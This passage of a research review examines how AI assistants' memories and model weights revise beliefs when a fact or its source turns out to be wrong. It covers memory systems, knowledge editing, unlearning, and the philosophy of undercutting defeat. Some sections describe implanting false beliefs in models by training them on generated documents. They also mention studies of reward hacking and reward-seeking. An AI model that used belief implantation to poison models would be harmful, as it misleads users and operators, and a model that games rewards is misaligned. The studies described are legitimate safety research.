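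With facts stored separately, the agent published 55% of objects one step from the failure and 71% of those at least three steps away. With Tether, it published 4 of 1,364. It saved checks by trusting most of the verdicts that the failure hadn't affected.

The other memory systems do less well, even though some are built to handle change. Graphiti marks a fact as invalid when a newer one contradicts it, but "the key has been revoked" doesn't contradict "the library passed". A-Mem mentioned the failed object for more than 99% of the affected objects. Most of the safety with both systems came from the agent rechecking nearly everything. In a smaller test where the researchers told the agent to trust its memory, it published 37% of the objects with an upstream failure when using A-Mem and 26% when using Graphiti.

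Flushing is the strongest alternative to Tether. It discards every passing verdict as soon as anything fails, so it needs no dependency records and can't overlook a link. It was as safe as Tether here but needed 32% more checks. This comparison probably makes flushing look better than it is, because the failures in FALLOUT occur late and close together. If failures kept occurring, an agent that flushed each time would check almost everything.

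Discarding good conclusions can also mean repeating finished work. Lin and colleagues work through a plan in which a joint release depends on two projects, and an audit receipt for one project turns out to be invalid. Leaving the plan alone has an expected loss of 0.25 on their scale. Correcting only the receipt reduces this to zero. Resetting both projects fixes the release decision but sometimes repeats completed work, so the expected loss is 0.125.

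### Links that nobody recorded

Tether's 0.3% result relies on users stating what an object depends on in the same message in which they ask the assistant to verify it. In a variant of the benchmark, users sometimes stated the dependency in a different session. In those cases, the agent published 9.4% of the objects with an upstream failure if users stated the dependency before the verdict, and 22.1% if they stated it afterwards.

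The missing links account for nearly all of this. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the memory held the complete chain, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. If a user had described the relation before the verdict was stored, the model recorded the link when, and only when, its search retrieved that description. If the relation came after the verdict was stored, the model had to add it to that verdict, but often stored it as a separate fact instead.

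Flushing remained completely safe in this variant but used 0.85 checks per object, compared with Tether's 0.60. Wang and colleagues advise an agent with incomplete links to verify everything if even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

Tether can also fail when the model doesn't record a failure in memory. In a test where a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both wrote the memory and acted on it, the agent published 30% of the objects with an upstream failure when using Tether, compared with 78% when using separate facts. But Tether did worse on objects that had failed themselves. The agent published 24% of them with Tether and 9% with separate facts. The model had not saved 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing.

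The researchers also replayed 24 real security advisories for libraries in the Go programming language. When a user forwarded an advisory and asked the assistant to recheck the affected versions, Tether prevented all bad downstream publications. When a user only mentioned an advisory in passing, the model usually didn't mark the affected versions as failing, and the agent published about two-thirds of them. It still published nothing that depended on those versions, but only because Tether withdraws a verdict whenever a newer version of something the verdict depends on appears. Without that rule, the agent would have published 54% of those dependents.

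An incomplete record of what each conclusion depended on can still identify most of the wrong ones. In their supply-chain simulations, Chae and colleagues asked a model to record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, these links reached only about half of the conclusions that had depended on a corrected fact. But across all chain lengths, they reached 95–100% of the conclusions that were actually wrong. The same number of random links, with equal accuracy, reached only about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions.

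The useful links connected a conclusion to facts that were enough to settle it. Suppose a parcel can be delivered if either the front desk or the loading bay is open, and the assistant knows that only the front desk is open. It concludes that the parcel can be delivered and links that conclusion to the front desk. It can leave out a link to the loading bay because news about the bay can't overturn the conclusion. If the front desk closes, the assistant has to consider both again.

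In FALLOUT, by contrast, an object passes only if everything it rests on passes, so every link is necessary. This helps explain why losing some links hurt Tether's results so much. How complete a dependency record has to be therefore depends on whether the agent's conclusions have alternative grounds or need all their grounds at once.

### Who supplies the dependencies?

Three other projects divide the work differently. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes changes along a ready-made map of dependencies. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's memories when the agent rejoins a team. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference memory built for the purpose to measure separately whether a memory detects a change and whether it then produces the right value.

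| System | Who supplies the dependencies | What happens to a withdrawn record | Does noticing a fault repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | A model, from what users state | It stays in memory but reads as unsettled | No, the agent has to run the check again |
| PACMI | The researchers | It stays in memory with a label, for questions about the past | Partly: the agent gets the new fact, but dependent records only get a label |
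| TRACE | A model, when the agent returns | It stays in an audit store, where the agent can't use it as a premise | No, the agent works without the record |
| MemShift's reference memory | Fixed rules, or a model's citations | A newly derived value takes its place | Only if the new value is right |

PACMI gives each record one of four labels. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the record of the old city becomes "superseded", a claim that depended on it becomes "needs verification", and a decision based on that claim becomes "historical only". All other records stay "active".

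The researchers supplied every link, and all 100 test cases had the same two-link chain. PACMI labelled every record correctly, but the researchers point out that this shows only that their program follows the links properly. It doesn't show an advantage over a method that was also given the links.

PACMI's answers provide better evidence. It made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, errors on such questions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. When changes were not passed along the chain, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories and one new fact, and the model saw five of these at a time, so it could usually work out the consequences unaided. Tether's links mattered more because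 its agent could see only a small part of the store.

The experiment also shows why an agent should keep the records it withdraws. A system that overwrote outdated memories correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, while PACMI correctly answered all of them.

TRACE has to find the dependencies itself. In its example, an agent leaves a team after the travel plan is complete. While it is away, the others change the hotel and the railway changes the train. When the agent returns, a model lists the events that might affect each of its memories, and a second step decides whether each event does. The surviving memories also have to pass checks on permission, date, relevance and source. If the remaining memories don't cover the agent's open tasks, TRACE blocks the return or starts the agent afresh.

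In one test of TRACE against two simple alternatives, restoring everything brought back stale information, and starting from nothing threw away valid information. With three different models, TRACE kept 92.6–98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4–99.5% of the stale information.

Xiong and colleagues also adapted the knock-on conflicts from STALE so that an agent leaves and returns. With Gemini 3 Flash, TRACE scored 88.8%, against 70.3% for the best alternative in the main comparison. Because the format changed, these scores aren't comparable with the original 55.2%. In a smaller trial with a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used about four times as many tokens. TRACE scored lower when the agent had been away longer. It also gave no consistent benefit on a benchmark where messages explicitly stated what they replaced, since ordinary memory systems could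 already handle that.

The check can come even later, once the agent has drafted an answer. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) has a model list the premises of the draft and judge whether each is valid, stale or unknown. This catches a bad premise wherever it came from. But the model still has to guess what the draft depends on, and its search can miss a change.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, a system that uses a more explicit test for dependence. Suppose an assistant knows that a user is free on Friday afternoon and concludes that a 3 p.m. review is feasible. Before the assistant schedules it, the user mentions a flight that afternoon. StateGraph checks whether the conclusion would still hold if the user weren't free and everything else stayed the same. If not, it records a strict dependency. It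 later withdraws a conclusion only if a strict dependency fails and no independent support remains. If a weaker dependency fails, it marks the conclusion as uncertain.

This rule is meant to avoid a common error in the retraction experiments, where models dropped conclusions that a second reason still supported. StateGraph identified affected records better than a reimplementation of CUPMem, by 6.9 points for records one step from the change and 26.0 points for records three or more steps away. But the researchers wrote all 50 test cases themselves. Yiqi Wang is also the first author of the Tether and PACMI papers, so these three results don't come from independent groups.

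The studies therefore differ in how much they assume about dependencies. PACMI's results depend entirely on links the researchers provided. Tether has to write its own links, but the users in FALLOUT state every relation explicitly, so the model never has to infer one. Chae and colleagues gave their model the rule behind each conclusion and the memories that conclusion might depend on. TRACE and StateGraph assume the least, and their results are the most relevant to an assistant reading ordinary email.

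In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a dependency map raised accuracy on simple questions about changing facts from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98% when the benchmark supplied each update in a structured form. The map still did better than ordinary retrieval when GPT-4o had to extract every update from raw text. Models can therefore build a useful map from text, at least when the text plainly states what has changed.

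### Noticing a fault and fixing it

In FALLOUT, an agent that notices a doubtful verdict can run a tool that always gives the right answer. No such tool exists for many stored conclusions. MemShift tests what happens when a language model has to work out the new value itself.

Its simulated users have a year of email, calendar entries, tasks and other records. The memory holds 48 items about each user, six of which depend on the user's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" might mean people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The user can change this definition without changing any of the records.

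After such a change, a memory that never noticed it had the right value for 7.5% of the affected definition items. A memory that noticed nearly every change and asked Qwen3.5-9B to derive the values again had 6.7% right. The scores are almost the same, but the first memory failed to detect the change and the second failed to repair the value. Xu and colleagues separate the two with an equation:

*accuracy after the change* = (1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

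Here *m* is the share of changes that the memory misses, *r* is how often its new values are right, and *a* is how often the value it uses is right when it misses a change. A memory that misses every change scores *a*, and one that misses none scores *r*. Detecting every change rather than none therefore raises the score by *r* − *a*, so detection helps only if the new values are right more often than the old ones.

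Across all the items that changed, detection added only 0.2 percentage points when Qwen3.5-9B derived the new values, but 26.9 points when a program calculated them exactly. When Qwen wrote its own programs to do the calculation, the gain was 25.4 points.

Stronger models need less help. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 derived the definition items, detection alone raised scores on them by 30 to 39 points. For definitions where the models could see all the relevant records, Sonnet got 94.4% of the new values right after the records changed, Opus got 91.7%, and Qwen got 36.8%.

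MemShift also shows that a memory can miss changes if it tracks only the records a model cites. Such a memory missed 16.9% of the changed items after revisions to the user's records and 32.4% after a redefinition. It detected the redefinitions themselves but missed later changes, mostly new records that became relevant after the model had derived the value. For example, when a model lists important contacts, it may cite only Ana's meetings because Ben hasn't had enough to qualify. If another meeting then qualifies Ben, the list is wrong even though none of the cited records has changed.

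The conclusion rested partly on no one else qualifying. Doyle's outlists can express such an absence, but someone has to record what to look out for. Xu and colleagues also tried watching every source that an item might draw on. This caught almost all the changes, but it triggered a new derivation for at least 99% of the items that hadn't changed, so it was much like flushing the whole memory.

To derive a value again, an agent also needs the material it came from. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared notes that kept a conclusion with notes that kept its source. On arithmetic problems, models never recovered the right answer from the conclusion alone, even when padding made those notes longer than the others. They could not work backwards from a total to the figures behind it.

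*Reclaim Evaluation* recommends keeping both the source and the conclusion drawn from it where space allows. But when space was tight, a small model recovered the right answer 95% of the time from notes with both, and 100% of the time from notes with only the source. The old conclusion sometimes led the model back to the wrong answer, even with the correct figures beside it.

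## Can a belief in a model's weights be withdrawn along with what rests on it?

A note can record a conclusion's source, but a model's weights usually contain no such record. Suppose the assistant learned in training that a client firm's office is on Mill Street, and the training data included pages from the directory that publishes made-up addresses. An operator can't tell whether the model learned the address from the directory. Deleting those pages from the data after training wouldn't change the weights.

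The weights don't record what rests on the address either. The model may also name the station nearest to the office. If it works this out from the address each time, correcting the address would correct the station too. If it learned the station separately, from a page that relied on the same directory, it would go on naming that station after the address was corrected. The answer before the correction is the same in both cases, so an operator can't tell which one applies by asking for the nearest station.

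### Changing one fact

Researchers usually represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the firm, office address, Mill Street), and change it by supplying a new object. They either edit selected weights or train the model further on text that asserts the new fact. ROME, an editing method, treats certain layers as a lookup table from subjects to facts about them, and makes a small change to the weights that alters what the table returns for the subject.

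When Lionel Messi joins Inter Miami, a model should also change its answers about his league and country of residence, but not about his mother. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models get such related facts right after their weights are edited. Even when the edit itself had worked, the editing methods averaged only 38–66% accuracy on the related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt did better, by 29 percentage points for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. In a sample of failures, the model gave its old answer at most a third of the time. More often it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer, so the edits had disturbed the related facts without correcting them.

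### What rational revision would require

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, gave the first clear account of why model editing is a problem of belief revision as well as engineering. They point out that an edit usually consists of a bare input and output, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or conversation. Pollock and Gillies had objected to AGM that nobody can revise a set of beliefs by a sentence without knowing how the agent learned that sentence. Model editing is an attempt to revise beliefs without that information.

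Even a trustworthy edit doesn't always determine how other beliefs should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear whether it should conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or neither. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few steps of training would lead a model to revise its other beliefs, since models have had little occasion to learn how. They learn to predict a fixed body of text, and later to give answers that match a fixed set of human judgements, but neither task requires them to work out what else should change when a fact does.

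To measure the shortfall, the researchers built a small world in which they could calculate the right answer. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about people and places, and trained a model with 83 million parameters on it from scratch. Some facts in this world made others more likely. Where someone studied, for example, affected their probable occupation. A separate Bayesian model, fitted to the same corpus, calculated how probable each statement should be before and after an edit. For occupations, the calculation is:

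*p*(occupation) = Σ<sub>school</sub> *p*(occupation | school) × *p*(school)

Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended a school where 80% of graduates become politicians, and 5% likely that they attended one where 10% do. The probability that this person is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 76.5%.

In one test, the researchers edited the model so that a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but didn't make the change. The table shows how often it agreed with the Bayesian model, for edits that should have changed a second fact about the same subject:

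| Fact | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that should change with it | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent kind of fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

An operator who checked only the edited fact and unrelated subjects would conclude that the edit had worked perfectly. The model was very small, and the researchers tried only one editing method, so the 1% doesn't predict how a large model would do. But the test shows that a model can learn a dependency well enough to use it in its answers and still not apply it when one of the facts changes.

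### How firmly models hold implanted claims

Further training has since proved much more effective than editing selected weights. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim is true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set, mixed with ordinary web text. The claims ranged from the plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). One was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F.

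They judged how deeply the model believed each claim by three properties:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.
- Robustness: the model keeps the claim when it reasons for longer, or when a second model argues against it over four turns.
- Internal representation: a simple classifier, trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, counts the claim as true.

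Weight editing did poorly throughout. A model given the claim in its prompt used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The models trained on documents generally met all three standards, except on the absurd claims. When the researchers made Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens, its belief hardly weakened, and it reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. The classifier usually labeled the implanted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false. A stricter classifier, trained to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, caught most of them, but it missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

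The documents used to obtain the generality results described the implications of each claim as well as the claim itself. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed but made them more varied, the models' direct answers barely changed, while their use of the claim elsewhere improved greatly. The models may therefore have read some of the apparent consequences rather than derived them from the claim, in which case those consequences could survive the claim's removal.

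A model also doesn't always apply an implanted claim consistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as the error when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a different limit. Researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to stop a model that learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but it didn't.

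### Correcting a claim and removing it

An operator who finds a false belief in a model can try retraining the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, taught a model false capitals for 11 countries and then corrected them. They tested the model with a game in which a program has to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.

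After the correction, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Yet the program picked the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It was right 88.4% of the time with models that had received the same correction but had never learned the falsehoods.

The program picked the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they were no longer guiding the answers. The model's answers had become nearly random, even where the true and false capitals were in the same group of four, so it made no difference which one the model believed. The correction had restored the fact but damaged the model's ability to use it. This result comes from one model, and it depended on how the model had learned the falsehoods. When the falsehoods had appeared alongside the true statements instead of replacing them, the program was still right 82.7% of the time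 after correction.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that a false story could persist in models' answers when its details were missing or corrected. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, but only seven of those answers gave the number 183. When the researchers used the correct figure of 24 in a further test but kept the phrase "arrests for arson", the models still asserted arrests in 58.3% of their answers.

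Sometimes there is no true statement to put in place of the false one. If a journal retracts a paper, a model should stop relying on it, but it may have no reason to believe the opposite. In AGM's terms, this calls for contraction and not revision. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to make two models forget 141 claims from retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained each model to unlearn its answers to one set, and tested it on both. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after:

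| Model and method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from related papers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 87.3 → 86.3 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 83.7 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama, preference method | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 83.7 → 66.2 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

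Gradient difference lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while protecting others. It mostly suppressed the answers to particular questions and left the claims in the model. The preference method treats the unwanted answers as ones to avoid. When the researchers applied it to Llama, its effect extended to a second set of questions about the same claims, but it also removed much that the model should have kept. Neither result amounts to withdrawing a claim. The test was also easy, because the second set of questions didn't cover the claims' consequences.

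### Discrediting the source

A retraction notice is often an undercutting defeater, and a model's training data may well include such notices. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly classified 82–88% of them as not retracted. They rarely classified an unretracted paper as retracted, so their correct answers weren't guesses. Their explanations suggest that they often just searched the abstract for a mention of a retraction. Thelwall didn't ask whether the models believed the findings, but a model that fails to connect a retraction with its paper has no obvious way to apply it to the paper's findings.

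Placing the defeater in the same document as the claim doesn't reliably help either. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted every kind of claim except absurd ones roughly as well as training on documents without the notice. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none also made no difference.

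The news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes similar experiments, in which models still believed claims from sources presented as unreliable, such as a debunked conspiracy website. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold medal. Models trained on the claim along with denials of it still predicted that he would easily beat an amateur runner, so they had also kept a belief that followed from the claim. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, lowered the average rate of belief to 39.9%.

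The way a document is marked as false may affect whether a model believes it. In informal experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false, but believed the document significantly less if it named a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert's denial. These framings may resemble how ordinary text signals that a claim is unreliable. Slocum and colleagues found one method that prevented belief entirely. They trained the model on conversations in which its instructions called the claim false and told it to pretend otherwise. Once they removed those instructions, the model no longer asserted the claim.

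In all these cases, the warning was part of the training. An assistant is more likely to hear about a bad source after training. Slocum and colleagues ran the closest test of this. They told models that already held an implanted claim, "You were just finetuned on something false," and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which used implanted beliefs to study what models aim for, found no clear instance of a model doubting those beliefs.

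The models weren't necessarily irrational to do this. The prompt names neither the claim nor its source, and Pollock argued that knowing there is an error somewhere among one's beliefs doesn't defeat each of them. The models could seldom identify the implanted claim when asked. The debates are stronger evidence of a fault, because there the second model pointed out specific contradictions. But the training documents had supplied invented studies and experts, which the models cited to defend the claim. Like the students who could still explain why bold people make good firefighters, they still had reasons for their belief.

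None of these studies tests whether a model stops relying on a claim's consequences when it learns, after training, that the claim came from a bad source. No other study that tests this has been found. A suitable experiment would train a model on two directories created for the purpose, with some addresses in both and others in only one. The researchers would then tell the model that the entries in one directory were made up, and give it tasks, such as pricing a delivery, that depend on the addresses without mentioning them. The model should stop relying on addresses that appeared only in the bad directory and keep those that the other also contained. It would need to have retained which directory or directories each address came from.

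Until someone runs such a test, operators can't count on a general warning about the directory to remove what the model learned from it. If they know which addresses it contained, they can state the corrections in the prompt, since prompted facts carried over to related questions better than edited ones. But in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the prompted claims were false and contradicted the model's training, and when challenged, the model often returned to what it had learned in training. It might abandon a true correction to a false belief in its weights just as easily.

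## What goes wrong when an agent cannot inspect its own reasons?

Presumptive justification lets an assistant keep using an address it learned in training, even though it usually can't look up where the address came from. The less likely the assistant is to notice a defeater, the riskier this default is.

### What it means to have noticed nothing

Call a stored belief sound if the agent formed it on good grounds and those grounds still hold. Let *r* be the chance that one of the agent's beliefs is sound. When a belief is unsound, the agent notices a defeater with probability *d*, the detection rate. When a belief is sound, the agent wrongly thinks it has noticed one with probability *f*, the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a belief is sound when the agent has noticed nothing:

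*P*(sound | no alarm) = *r*(1 − *f*) / [*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)]

Here *r*(1 − *f*) is the share of beliefs that are sound and raise no alarm, and (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) is the share that are unsound and raise no alarm.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the assistant has stored 1,000 addresses, 900 of them are sound, and it never raises a false alarm:

| Detection rate | Unsound addresses caught | Unsound addresses left | Chance that a remaining address is sound |
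|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 97.8% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 90.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |

With a detection rate of 0.1, noticing nothing wrong raises the assistant's confidence by less than one percentage point. The difference between detection rates matters more when a plan depends on several beliefs. If a plan depends on five independent beliefs, the chance that all five are sound is 90% at the higher detection rate and 62% at the lower one.

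False alarms also make silence less informative. In Kraishan's experiments with faulty tools, models reported a problem in 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, but also in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked. If 90% of a tool's results were right and the rest were plausible but wrong, a result the model did not flag would be right 94% of the time. If the agent raises alarms equally often for sound and unsound beliefs, so that *d* = *f*, silence is no evidence that a belief is sound.

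Repeated chances to notice a defeater don't make up for a low detection rate if the agent misses it for the same reason each time. Suppose the assistant has an independent 10% chance each month of noticing that an address is unsound. After a year without an alarm, it can be 97% confident in the address. But if it overlooks the defeater because it has no record of the source, it will overlook it every month, and a year without an alarm will be no stronger evidence than a month without one.

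### Why undercutting defeaters are easy to miss

To notice a defeater, an agent has to receive the information and then connect it to the right belief. That connection is easier to make from a message that a client has moved, because the message names the client, than from news that a directory contains made-up addresses.

Suppose the assistant receives 90% of the relevant news about both moves and sources. If it connects 95% of the messages about moves to the right address, it detects about 86% of the news about moves. If it has recorded the source of only one address in ten, it detects 9% of the news about sources. The assistant can therefore be good at noticing rebutting defeaters but almost unable to notice undercutting ones.

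An assistant without records can still learn a little from the news about the directory if it knows roughly how many of its addresses came from there. Suppose it was 95% confident in each address and knows that one in ten came from the directory, whose entries are worthless. Its confidence in each address should fall to about 86%. That is too low for the addresses from other sources and far too high for those from the directory, and the assistant can't tell which are which.

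### Does undercutting require a belief about one's reasons?

These examples assume that an agent must know what its belief rests on before an undercutting defeater can affect that belief. Philosophers disagree about this. *Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath, 2021) discusses a case adapted from Scott Sturgeon. A milk taster thinks she judges milk by taste alone, but she actually judges it only by smell. She decides that a batch is fine. Then someone misleadingly tells her that she is hallucinating smells.

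On John Pollock's definition, the taster now has an undercutting defeater, because she has a reason to doubt that the milk would smell this way to her only if it were fine. Yet it seems reasonable for her to keep her belief, since as far as she knows, smell had nothing to do with it. Sturgeon concludes that learning that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a belief only if the person thinks the belief is based on that source. Conversely, if the taster learned that her sense of taste was unreliable, she would have to give up her belief, even though it was never based on taste.

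Sturgeon (2022) argues in *Rationality and Higher-order Awareness* that people keep a "running tab" on how they formed their recent beliefs, and that much ordinary rationality depends on it. He imagines Una, who is like other people except that she can't think about her own mind. She asks 100 people on a street how they vote, 87 say they are Republicans, and she concludes that most of the neighbourhood is Republican. Then she learns that people on this street answer questions by flipping a coin.

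Anyone else who saw that the 87 replies reflect coin flips should drop the conclusion about the neighbourhood. Una sees this too, but she doesn't know that she believes anything about the neighbourhood, or that the replies are why she believes it. Sturgeon thinks she should keep her belief and only stop thinking that it explains the replies. He is describing what Una can take credit or blame for as a thinker, and he leaves open whether her belief is irrational in some other sense.

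Losing track of reasons can also produce new false beliefs. In another of Sturgeon's examples, someone believes that there are apples in the fridge and infers that there are apples or oranges, then looks and sees no apples. If they remember why they believed there were apples or oranges, they will drop that belief. Una would keep it and conclude that there are oranges. An assistant could make the same mistake if it inferred from the Mill Street address that the office was on Mill Street or Hill Street, and stored only that conclusion. If it then learned that the office was not on Mill Street, it would send the courier to Hill Street, despite never having had evidence that the office was there.

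Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, defends a view close to Sturgeon's that requires less of the believer. On this view, someone who checks their watch and believes it is ten o'clock is committed to the claim that the belief came from the watch, even if they haven't thought about it, as long as they would accept it on reflection. An undercutting defeater challenges such a commitment. Melis infers that unreflective agents can have rebutting defeaters but not undercutting ones.

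He also allows for people who are wrong about their source. If the milk taster's nose is unreliable, her actual justification is in one sense defeated, even though she may be unable to recognize this. A belief can therefore lose its support without the agent being able to tell. An operator deciding whether to trust an assistant's addresses needs to know whether they have lost their support, but the assistant can act only on what it can detect.

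### McGrath's reply

McGrath accepts Sturgeon's verdict on the milk taster but not his general conclusion. He considers a pollster who infers that about 87% of Texans will vote Republican because 87% of respondents said they would. The pollster then learns that the respondents answered by flipping a coin. This is a reason to doubt that the replies indicate how Texans will vote, so the pollster can no longer properly infer the votes from the replies. McGrath's explanation involves only replies and votes, so the pollster doesn't need any belief about what their belief is based on.

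McGrath says the coin flips would still defeat the conclusion even if the pollster wrongly thought it rested on better evidence, because people are answerable for the basis they actually have.

The milk taster, by contrast, goes directly from an experience to the belief that the milk is fine, without inferring it from a premise about how the milk smells. Learning that the experience is unreliable makes it wrong to reason "I have this experience, so the milk is fine", but she never reasoned that way. McGrath concludes that only a reason to think her belief had an unreliable basis could defeat it, and she would need some idea of its basis to have such a reason. He calls this kind of defeat higher-order defeat.

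He uses the distinction to argue that beliefs based on other people's word are inferences. Someone who learns that an informant is insincere can explain their doubt by saying that the informant might easily have said this even if it were false. They don't have to mention their own mind, as they would if testimony worked like the milk taster's sense of smell.

McGrath is right about the pollster, but his reply helps an agent only while it still has the premise. With the email in its context window, the assistant can reason that the email names Mill Street, so the office is there. If it then learns that the email copied a bad directory, it can see that the email no longer supports this conclusion, without needing a theory of its own mind. Once software has replaced the email with a note reading "client's office: Mill Street", the assistant has the conclusion but not the premise. An address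 in the weights is more like the milk taster's belief, since training shaped the answer in a way the model can't observe. In both cases, the assistant needs separate information about where the address came from.

The two sides may also be discussing different failures. *Dualism about undercutting defeat* points out that a belief can be irrational because it doesn't respond correctly to the person's reasons or because it doesn't fit their other attitudes. On this view, whether an undercutting defeater requires the person to have a belief about what their belief is based on depends on what is being defeated.

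On Sturgeon's account, an agent can also respond to some undercutting defeaters after it has forgotten a belief's source. He imagines someone who has forgotten why they believe that Texas is bigger than Germany, but still trusts the belief because their Texan family constantly discusses the state and checks its facts. Then they learn that the family plays down everything about Germany, including its size, without checking. This undermines their reason for trusting the belief, whoever first told them. Similarly, suppose the assistant relies on an unexplained address because its address notes are usually right. If it learns that a software fault corrupted those notes in March, it has a reason to check the address. It needs to know only that the note is an address and dates from March.

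### Responding without thinking about beliefs

Some philosophers doubt that an agent needs to be able to think about its beliefs. Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, imagines a thermometer with a red light that comes on when its readings are unreliable. An agent could simply be disposed to stop relying on the thermometer whenever the light is on. It would then respond correctly to an undercutting defeater without having the concept of a belief.

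Hofmann argues that the difficulty is learning this. A parent might tell a child to ignore the thermometer when the light is red. A child who doesn't understand what a belief is might conclude that the temperature is different from the one shown, treating an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one. Trial and error might teach the same wrong lesson. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in one of Park and colleagues' retraction experiments.

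Doyle's reason maintenance system shows that an engineer can build in the disposition to withdraw a conclusion when its source turns out to be bad, even in a program that has no concept of belief. So an agent needs a stored link from each conclusion to its grounds, but it doesn't need a belief about that link. The philosophical dispute is mostly about whether withdrawing a conclusion in this way counts as rational.

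Hofmann also argues that responding to undercutting defeaters is less basic than forming beliefs for good reasons, since an agent needs well-founded beliefs before it can act rationally. Many beliefs lapse without a defeater. Someone who hears the doorbell but stays on the phone believes that a visitor is at the door now, and responding properly to the bell includes dropping that belief after a while. This is a fair point about small children, whose beliefs are mostly of this kind, but it is less reassuring about an assistant, because a written note that a visitor is at the door stays in memory until something removes it.

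Researchers have used animal experiments to investigate whether undercutting requires reflection. *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023) proposes that responding to undercutting defeaters would show that an animal can assess its reasons, not just react to evidence. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey, 2025) describes learning to respond to some of these defeaters as the way children move from unreflective to reflective belief revision.

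*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports a direct test with 22 chimpanzees. Food was in one of two places. In one version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that place. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple on it or a clear screen that left the evidence intact. In another version, the chimpanzee chose a place because of a rattle, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the sound, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched to the other place significantly more often after the picture or the stone (*p* < 0.001), and the effect did not differ between sight and sound.

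This is suggestive, but a chimpanzee would also switch if it took the stone as a sign that that place had no food. Because there were only two places, it is hard to tell whether the chimpanzee lost a reason to choose one or gained a reason to choose the other.

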